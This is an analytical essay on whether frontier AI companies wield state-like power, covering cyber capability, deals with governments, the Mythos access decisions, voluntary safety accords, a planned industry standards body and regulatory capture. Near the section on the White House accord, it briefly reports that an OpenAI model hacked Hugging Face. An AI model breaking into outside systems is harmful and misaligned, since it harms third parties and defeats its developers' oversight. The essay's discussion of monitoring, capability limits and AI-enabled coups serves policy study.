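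On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in a joint notice the same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

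Governments have traditionally done much of the secret work on breaking codes. When they succeed, they can warn the public so that people can protect themselves, or they can stay silent and read other people's messages. The US government has a formal process for deciding what its agencies should do with software flaws they discover. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice before any official knew about it. They reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They mention no legal duty to do so, and a less scrupulous company might have kept quiet.

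Even then, its advantage would probably not have lasted. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and others may follow. The weaknesses also lose their value as organisations switch to the newer standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by mid-2027. But if any of the affected algorithms keep messages secret, someone who recorded old traffic could still read it after the switch.

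### Whether an illegal capability is force

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime in the United States to break into someone else's computer, with no exception for AI companies. A developer with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore harm outsiders but has no general authority to do so. The Pinkertons at Homestead were in a similar legal position, although they had come intending to fight.

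Weber's definition of the state refers to physical force. Copying a ministry's files is spying rather than force, but shutting down a power station or a hospital's computers can injure and kill people, much as physical force does. The same model might do either, and a test score cannot show which its owner would choose. Dahl also treats a capability as only a base of power until it changes what somebody does.

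To coerce a government, a company would have to make a threat and say what it wanted, which would usually reveal who was responsible. Its risk of punishment would then depend mainly on whether the government could act against it. Police can reach an American developer's offices, staff and servers, so such a threat would be reckless under present conditions. Secret spying or sabotage would be less risky and could damage a rival or an investigation, but neither would let the company give orders as the East India Company did in Bengal.

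Legal authority would change this calculation most directly. Members of Congress have proposed letting private companies "hack back" at people who attack them, notably in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2017, which did not pass. Such a law would resemble Pennsylvania's dollar commissions, because the company would choose its targets with the state's permission. A contract to carry out attacks for the armed forces would be different as long as officers chose the targets. But if the armed forces could no longer operate without the company, it would have a form of control over them because it could refuse to cooperate.

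Weak enforcement could have a similar effect without any change in the law. Investigators might be unable to trace an attack, or might depend on the suspect's own models to do so. Officials might decline to prosecute a company whose help they needed. A cyber operation would also be easier to hide than the Coal and Iron Police, because it could need only a handful of people instead of thousands. Some researchers fear that replacing people with AI could make a coup easier.

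Giving the government an equally good model would help, though perhaps less than it seems. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in a September blog post reported by Martin that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But even without better hackers, a government can send police with a warrant if it can find out who was responsible.

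## Company diplomacy: agreements with governments and decisions about access

Many governments want what AI companies sell, so the companies rarely need to make threats. They sign agreements with ministries, hire former politicians and send their chief executives to summits. People often call this diplomacy, and some of it resembles the work of a foreign ministry.

Diplomacy involves representation, negotiation and recognition. An ambassador represents a state in negotiations with the host government, which recognises the ambassador by accepting their credentials and exempting them from prosecution. AI companies often negotiate with governments, but they represent only themselves, and no country gives OpenAI's staff diplomatic immunity.

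### Treaties, memoranda and contracts

A treaty is an agreement under international law between states, or between organisations that states have created. It binds the country, so it still applies after a change of government. If one side breaks a treaty, the other can retaliate within limits, or sue at the International Court of Justice if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, but it usually isn't legally binding, so either can stop without owing the other money. A sales contract binds the buyer and the seller, and a court or arbitrator can make whoever breaks it pay damages.

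The Dutch East India Company could make treaties because its charter let it do so in the Dutch Republic's name. No AI company has that authority. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, Britain argued at the International Court of Justice that the company's 1933 agreement with Iran was also a treaty between the two countries. The court ruled in 1952 that the agreement was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation, and that the court had no jurisdiction over the dispute. The company got more protection from its home government than from its contract. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 it helped the United States overthrow the Iranian prime minister.

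### National partnerships and "sovereign AI"

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering to help governments build data centres on their own soil, supply their citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and raise a national fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres. The company wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. By December 2025, it said it had worked with more than 50 countries, according to Euronews (2025).

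That number covers very different kinds of work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum with Chile on training civil servants and helping start-ups. The agreement is non-binding and includes no investment (Constantin, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, 2026).

Stargate UAE is far larger, a $30 billion computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the United Arab Emirates would also invest in American Stargate sites and make ChatGPT available nationwide.

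The US government also obtained a concession from the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This helps OpenAI by keeping out Chinese rivals, but it is a foreign-policy concession, and only Washington could offer the export permissions that secured it. The cluster is part of a larger campus that the two governments announced together. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

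On the Emirati side, G42 is hard to separate from the state. Its controlling figure, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

The partners also need a state to defend the site. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' sources said officials now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, may put some of it underground, and are adding missile and drone interceptors to the design.

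Abu Dhabi signed four more agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, covering government services, energy, investment and education. It also began a pilot in which AI helps check food imports, but officials still make the final decision on each application, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI funding round (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). If they invest, OpenAI will depend on the Gulf for money as well as electricity and land, which gives the host governments considerable leverage.

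Companies market many such deals as "sovereign AI". In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that selling sovereignty as a product lets the seller decide what the word means. They use Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty to show how much the label can hide. A data centre on national soil gives a government more control over which data cross its border, but the government is still subject to outside authority if the chips need an American export licence and the model comes from an American company.

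Some governments also care about what a model tells their citizens. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, contrary to the South Korean government's position. That answer spurred efforts to build Korean models.

Yew and colleagues compare these deals with the concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the oil was already in the host country's ground, while AI companies bring the resource with them. This difference weakens the host's position. Iran could nationalise its oilfields and still have oil, but a government that seized a data centre would get the chips and lose its supply of new models.

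### The British memorandum, clause by clause

OpenAI's agreement with Britain is short and public. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has three working sections. On adoption, the two sides agree to look for ways to use advanced models in government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education. On infrastructure, OpenAI agrees to help identify ways to deliver the government's existing plans, and may explore a role in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Under the last section, OpenAI may share more technical information with Britain's AI Security Institute.

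Under the memorandum, OpenAI offers expertise and perhaps some early knowledge of what its models can do, while the government offers introductions to its departments and a public endorsement. Almost every specific commitment is qualified by "may", and the memorandum specifies no sums of money, quantities of chips or deadlines. Either side can leave at any time, because the memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding". It also leaves future procurement decisions open, so the government can buy from a rival.

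The memorandum provides no computing, so Britain would lose none if OpenAI left. The computing was supposed to come from a separate project, Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale. The plan was for 8,000 chips at first and up to 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction under way for data-centre capacity at the project's Cobalt Park site.

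By mentioning regulation, OpenAI gave British ministers a reason to change their rules. Car manufacturers bargain with governments over new factories in the same way. The Next Web identified AI copyright as the main regulatory complaint. On Dahl's measure, the pause gave OpenAI power only if it made ministers more likely to change the rules.

When a company drops out of a data centre project, another may take its place, as happened in Norway. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a planned data centre at Narvik that Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker would own, with OpenAI as its first customer. OpenAI never concluded a contract, and Microsoft rented the capacity instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI now plans to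 lease computing there through Microsoft. Norway kept its data centre because a local investor and a specialist builder owned the site, and because another American company wanted the capacity.

In October 2026 Britain announced a biosecurity laboratory backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in technology credits, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026). A credit lets the holder use a supplier's product up to a stated value. If the two companies provide the credits, the credits will cost them less than their face value, and the laboratory won't be able to spend them on a rival's models.

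### Former ministers and the G7 lunch

In December 2025 OpenAI hired George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, to run OpenAI for Countries. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, had become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft two months earlier. Former ministers know how governments make decisions and can get access to officials, but they no longer have authority to commit their country to anything. Banks hire them for the same reasons, and Osborne came to OpenAI from an investment bank. The appointments show that AI companies want more business with governments. It would be a stronger sign of diplomatic standing if foreign governments posted accredited envoys to a company and negotiated with it on matters other than its products.

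The companies came closer to that on 17 June 2026, when the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, held a working lunch on AI in Évian, France. The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The heads of smaller developers, including France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, were also due to attend, according to the Associated Press's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

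At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and Altman proposed an international forum for testing models. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that the leaders made no binding commitments. Discussing rules for the whole world is much closer to a foreign minister's work than selling chatbots to a ministry is. But the executives attended as guests of the French presidency and could not vote on anything. Amodei and Hassabis also asked for their own government to take the lead, which suggests that their companies were not trying to escape its control.

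### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most consequential dealings with other countries in 2026 concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company announced that it would restrict the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

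In April, Anthropic named eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Amazon's cloud customers could not sign up themselves. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), account staff would contact organisations already on the access list.

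No foreign government was among the named partners, but Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, so at least one had some access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access at the start of June and lost it eleven days later, according to *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni.

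ENISA lost access because the US government barred non-Americans from using the newer Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations "following the US government's approval".

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the restricted model | Who decided |
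|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven American partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic, while in talks with US officials |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the US government and others |
| 12 June | No customers | The US government barred foreigners, and Anthropic suspended everyone |
| Later | A set of American organisations | Anthropic, with US government approval |
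| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three levels of access | Anthropic |

Between April and early June, Anthropic was largely deciding whose hospitals, banks and power companies could check their software first. Governments make similar choices when they share intelligence with or sell weapons to some allies and not others. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a power company serving six million Danes could not affect that many. If Anthropic chose partners by the number of people at risk, it favoured large countries and multinational suppliers, however badly a small country needed help.

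Exclusion did less harm than it might have, because partners were repairing software used worldwide. A country outside the programme still benefited when a partner fixed a flaw in Linux, but it got no such help with systems that only its own government used, such as a tax database written twenty years ago. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, so its control over access would be valuable only while its lead lasted.

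Government testers also depend on companies' decisions about access. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that companies give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A company that disliked a government institute's findings could deny it access to the next release.

Anthropic's control over access looked like a public function and affected people outside the company, but it did not meet the working definition of quasi-sovereign power because it could be revoked. The US government overrode it with a single order, an option the governments of Denmark and France did not have.

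### Independent parties or instruments of the state

Segal sees the laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. They could, for instance, cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation. On this reading, OpenAI's agreements are the beginnings of an independent foreign policy.

There is also good evidence for the opposite reading, in which the companies serve as instruments of American policy. OpenAI describes its partnerships as coordinated with the US government, and the Commerce Department's export programme supported the agreement with Chile. Sometimes the government makes the deal itself. In November 2026 it agreed with Qatar to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" is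 the department's abbreviation for "super intelligence".)

Coordination between a company and a government does not show which is directing the other. A company that needs export licences would say it was working closely with Washington whether it was following instructions or had persuaded officials to adopt its own plan. Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should treat the export programme as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway.

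Cases where the company and its home government want different things would be more informative. If Washington told a developer to stop serving an ally, and the developer kept its agreement with that ally for months without serious punishment, that would be strong evidence of independence. So would a developer cutting off a country that Washington wanted it to supply. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic complied with the order even though it meant suspending its own customers.

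Stargate UK is a weaker test in the other direction. The American and British governments had signed a memorandum of their own that promoted exports of chips, data centres and models (White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*), but OpenAI still paused the project because it disliked the costs and the rules. If OpenAI were purely an instrument of American policy, it would probably have gone ahead. But nothing suggests that Washington pressed it to continue, so the episode shows only that the company can turn down business its government favours. The cases so far fit a government that can veto what its companies do abroad but otherwise leaves them to pursue their own commercial interests.

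Foreign officials could also record whom they have to persuade to restore service when it stops. If a call to the company is enough, the company probably had control, and if only a call to Washington works, the government did. This test can fail if the company and the government each say the other is responsible, as Ukraine found with Starlink.

The two readings call for different precautions. Contracts with several American developers protect a ministry against a company acting independently, but not against Washington. On his way to the G7, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said the suspension of Anthropic's models showed the need to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Segal doubts such countries can catch up if frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, computing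 power and capital.

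## Company rule-making: standards, self-regulation and the sharing of wealth

American developers mostly bargain with foreign governments one at a time, but in the United States they have begun writing rules together for their whole industry. The president has encouraged this, though it has very little basis in law. Making rules that bind everyone is a public function, but most company rules don't bind everyone.

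### Terms, standards and laws

A company's terms of service are a contract that customers accept when they sign up and can end by leaving. OpenAI can forbid its customers from using its models to write malware, but the ban does not apply to people using a rival's models.

An industry standard is a common way of doing things that companies adopt because it suits them or because buyers expect it. It has no legal force unless a public authority grants it. For example, a private association has published America's National Electrical Code for more than a century. Electricians must obey it because states and cities have written it into their laws, a decision those governments can reverse.

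Even without legislation, a standard can also bind people who never agreed to it. If every bank refuses to lend to builders who ignore a private building code, any builder who needs a loan must follow it. Something similar could happen in AI, because Google rents chips to rival developers and Nvidia sells them to nearly everyone. If such suppliers dealt only with developers who met a private safety standard, a small developer would have to meet it or go without computing power.

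We can judge how far a private rule is from a public one by asking who can hear an appeal from someone the rule harms, who enforces it, and who can dissolve the body that wrote it. For an ordinary law, the answers are the courts, public officials and the legislature.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

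Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls, monitors whether they work, hires an independent auditor to check them, and creates a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking into other people's systems, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

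Listed companies already have their accounts checked in much the same way, by outside auditors who report to a committee of directors. Unlike the AI accord, however, finance has laws that specify what the accounts must contain, a public board that inspects the auditors, and possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". He also said that about ten people would join a committee to watch over the enterprise. The committee could only ask for documents unless it had the legal power to demand them.

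The companies' promises might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

Several of the same companies had made voluntary promises to the Biden administration in 2023, including that internal and outside testers would try to make their models misbehave. The companies intended those promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three years later, Congress had still not passed any. The 2026 accord adds outside audits and board committees, and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

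How much an outside audit reveals depends on what the auditor may publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. Readers still have to take the main findings largely on trust, whereas a regulator could have read the same evidence and acted on it without publishing it.

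Internal controls can also fail because managers ignore them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models months before one of the models hacked Hugging Face, and that the company did not act on the concerns.

### How FINRA works

The accord does not create a permanent body to write rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one themselves, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members.

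Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and it can bar an individual broker from the industry for life.

A broker who faces charges gets a hearing before a three-person panel and can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It can rewrite them, and it can suspend or revoke the registration FINRA needs to operate. Industry pays for FINRA, but public members must outnumber industry representatives on its board, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

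American courts take public supervision of private regulators seriously. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that expulsion could put the firm out of business at once, and that the Constitution probably does not let a private body do that on its own authority.

Supervision does not guarantee competence. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and both FINRA and the SEC examined it without discovering his fraud.

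### The planned Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

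The Trump administration considered a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. The companies had wanted federal oversight. When the order failed to win enough support inside the administration, they decided to go ahead without it, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

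Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. According to Stan, its rules would cover how developers test a model before releasing it, how they report safety incidents, and who may work as an outside auditor. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about running it, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*. They are also discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department does now. If it replaced that centre, it would take over a public function.

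| Feature | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by federal law | Voluntary |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion, lifetime bars | None announced |
| Appeals | Internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | None planned |
| Majority of the board | Public members | Not announced |

Under these plans, the Authority would be an industry body like FINRA, but it would lack nearly everything that gives FINRA power or keeps it in check. A developer that disliked a test result could resign. The Authority would therefore do little to protect public safety, but it would also have little power to abuse. It would be more worrying if it later gained power over outsiders, for example because cloud companies or insurers required its certificate, and still had no supervisor.

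Funding is another difficulty. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need world-class researchers and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using money from outside the industry to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and having AI companies pay for shared testing equipment.

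FINRA has also never had to handle anything like an unreleased frontier model. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the most valuable targets for foreign spies. Allied governments would hesitate to let an American industry-funded body set international standards.

### Agreed limits on capability

Rules about testing leave each company free to build models as capable as it likes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies also agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

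A limit needs a measure. A week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, its loss is the average

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain number until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

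Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a METR researcher who thinks it is much better than limiting computing power, because developers keep learning to get more from the same chips.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could therefore stop improving the earlier stage and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would make its models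 more capable without changing their measured loss.

The companies would also have to measure perplexity in the same way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 100 pieces, its loss per piece is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other divides it into 200 pieces, its perplexity is about 2.7, even though it predicts no better.

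Anthropic had already suggested other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they depend on records that only the company holds. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, which would help if those organisations could publish their findings.

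None of this limits anyone yet. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a published number would at least let outsiders see when a company had broken its commitment. But in Pachocki's version, each company would adopt the limits on its own, and no outside body would judge whether its safeguards were good enough. A binding limit on how capable a technology may become would resemble arms control, which governments normally negotiate.

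### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

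The subscribers must show that the companies agreed to act together. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and a signed document setting a common limit would be much stronger. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who gets to write them and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times. A thirty-day test is a small burden for a company with thousands of staff, but it could be a serious one for a company with fifty.

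An older case suggests what could happen if a private standards body harmed such a company. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas firms run by Harold Silver, without giving him an explanation or a hearing. Silver sued under antitrust law and won in the Supreme Court in 1963, partly because the SEC then had no power to review the exchange's decision. Courts are more willing to excuse restrictions on competition that a regulator oversees, so public supervision protects a self-regulatory organisation as well as the public. The planned Authority would lack that protection. Those it harmed could use antitrust law as a kind of appeal, though this might take years, as it did for Silver.

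### Shares instead of taxes

The companies are also planning how to share the wealth AI brings in, and VandeHei and Allen describe three such plans. Just before its share sale, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Musk promised every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, a gift worth $10.5 billion at October's prices. Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest the stake on the public's behalf.

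These gifts are very large, but they could replace only a small part of a tax system. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, its pledge comes to $100 billion, about as much as the federal government collects in a week. Musk's gift would be worth around $145 to each of roughly 73 million children. At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year could send every American about $7 a year. Alaska's oil fund, which inspired Altman's idea, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

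Donations could grow enormously if AI does as much for the economy as the companies expect, but donors would still choose how much to give, when and to whom. With a tax, a legislature decides who pays and how to spend the money. Alaska did not need oil companies to offer a share of their wealth, because the state owned the oil and its constitution requires it to save part of the royalties.

Altman's plan comes closest to a public arrangement because it would probably need approval from Congress and would put the shares in public hands. It would also give the government a reason to protect OpenAI's profits, much as the East India Company's yearly payments gave Britain a financial interest in the Company's control of Bengal. A government that owned 5% of every large developer would have less reason to favour one over another, but it would still lose money whenever it restrained the industry.

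Gifts can also make particular places dependent on the companies that give them. According to NPR, Trump said the executives had agreed to respond to local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or helping to reduce energy costs. A school board that relies on a yearly donation has to consider whether it will lose the money if it opposes the next data centre. If the same money came from property tax, the company would owe it whether or not the board objected.

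None of these pledges by itself gives a company quasi-sovereign power, because people can refuse a gift and Congress can still tax the giver. But the pledges could influence whether Congress does so. If they reduced the chance of a new tax on AI companies from 40% to 25%, then by Dahl's measure the companies would have a power of 0.15 over Congress in this matter.

### Expertise and the last word

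Supporters of self-regulation argue that only the companies understand their models and that legislatures are too slow. Trump told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, as Duball reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

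Critics doubt that the companies will put the public first. The computer scientist Robin Jia told NPR that incidents such as the recent hacks will have greater consequences as the models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation because developers impose the harms of their race on everyone else. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest.

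The supporters are right about expertise, which is a reason to let the companies' engineers help write the tests, but not to give the companies the final say. Brokers know more about their trade than SEC commissioners do, but the commissioners still approve FINRA's rules. Government can also act quickly, as the June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline showed. In October, weeks after endorsing the voluntary accord, the White House said that reporting security incidents was "not optional".

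Under present plans, the only outside body that could hear an appeal against the Standards Authority's decisions would be a court, in a separate lawsuit, and nobody could make a member obey. The members could close the Authority whenever it became inconvenient. Congress would have the legal right to replace it with a public regulator at any time, but would need government staff who knew how to test frontier models. If the Commerce Department's testers left for better-paid jobs at the Authority and the department closed its centre, Congress could no longer take the work back in practice.

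## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from lobbying

A company that can steer the officials who write the rules has less need to make its own rules. People call this regulatory capture, but they also use the term for almost any decision an industry likes. AI companies are spending more than ever on lobbying and elections, and some of that is the ordinary pressure every industry puts on government.

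### Four ways to stop an inspection

Suppose a law requires a public agency to test AI models before release, and a developer wants the tests to stop. If the developer hires people to argue its case to officials, that is lobbying, which is legal and which charities and trade unions also do. If it shows that the last fifty tests found nothing its own engineers had missed, and the agency stops testing for that reason, it has persuaded the agency with a good argument and the public may be better off. But if the tests were finding serious faults, and the agency stops because the developer has hinted that it will give the agency's managers well-paid jobs, the developer has captured the agency. State capture is when a company makes improper payments to shape the laws themselves, for instance by bribing legislators to repeal the testing requirement.

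In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development measured state capture by surveying firms in 22 formerly communist countries about practices such as the sale of parliamentary votes, court decisions and presidential decrees. The average share of firms that said these practices significantly affected them ranged from 6% in Uzbekistan to 41% in Azerbaijan. Uzbekistan was a dictatorship in which private firms had little chance to buy laws, so a low score does not mean that a government serves its public.

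### Stigler's theory and an arithmetical mistake

Until the 1960s most economists assumed that regulation worked. In an essay for Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman recalls that they took it almost for granted that electricity would cost much more without it, though nobody had checked. Stigler and Friedland tested this assumption in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). Around 1920, about a third of American states did not yet regulate electricity companies, so they compared prices in those states with prices in the rest, allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and cheap hydroelectric power. Prices differed by less than 5%, which could easily have been chance.

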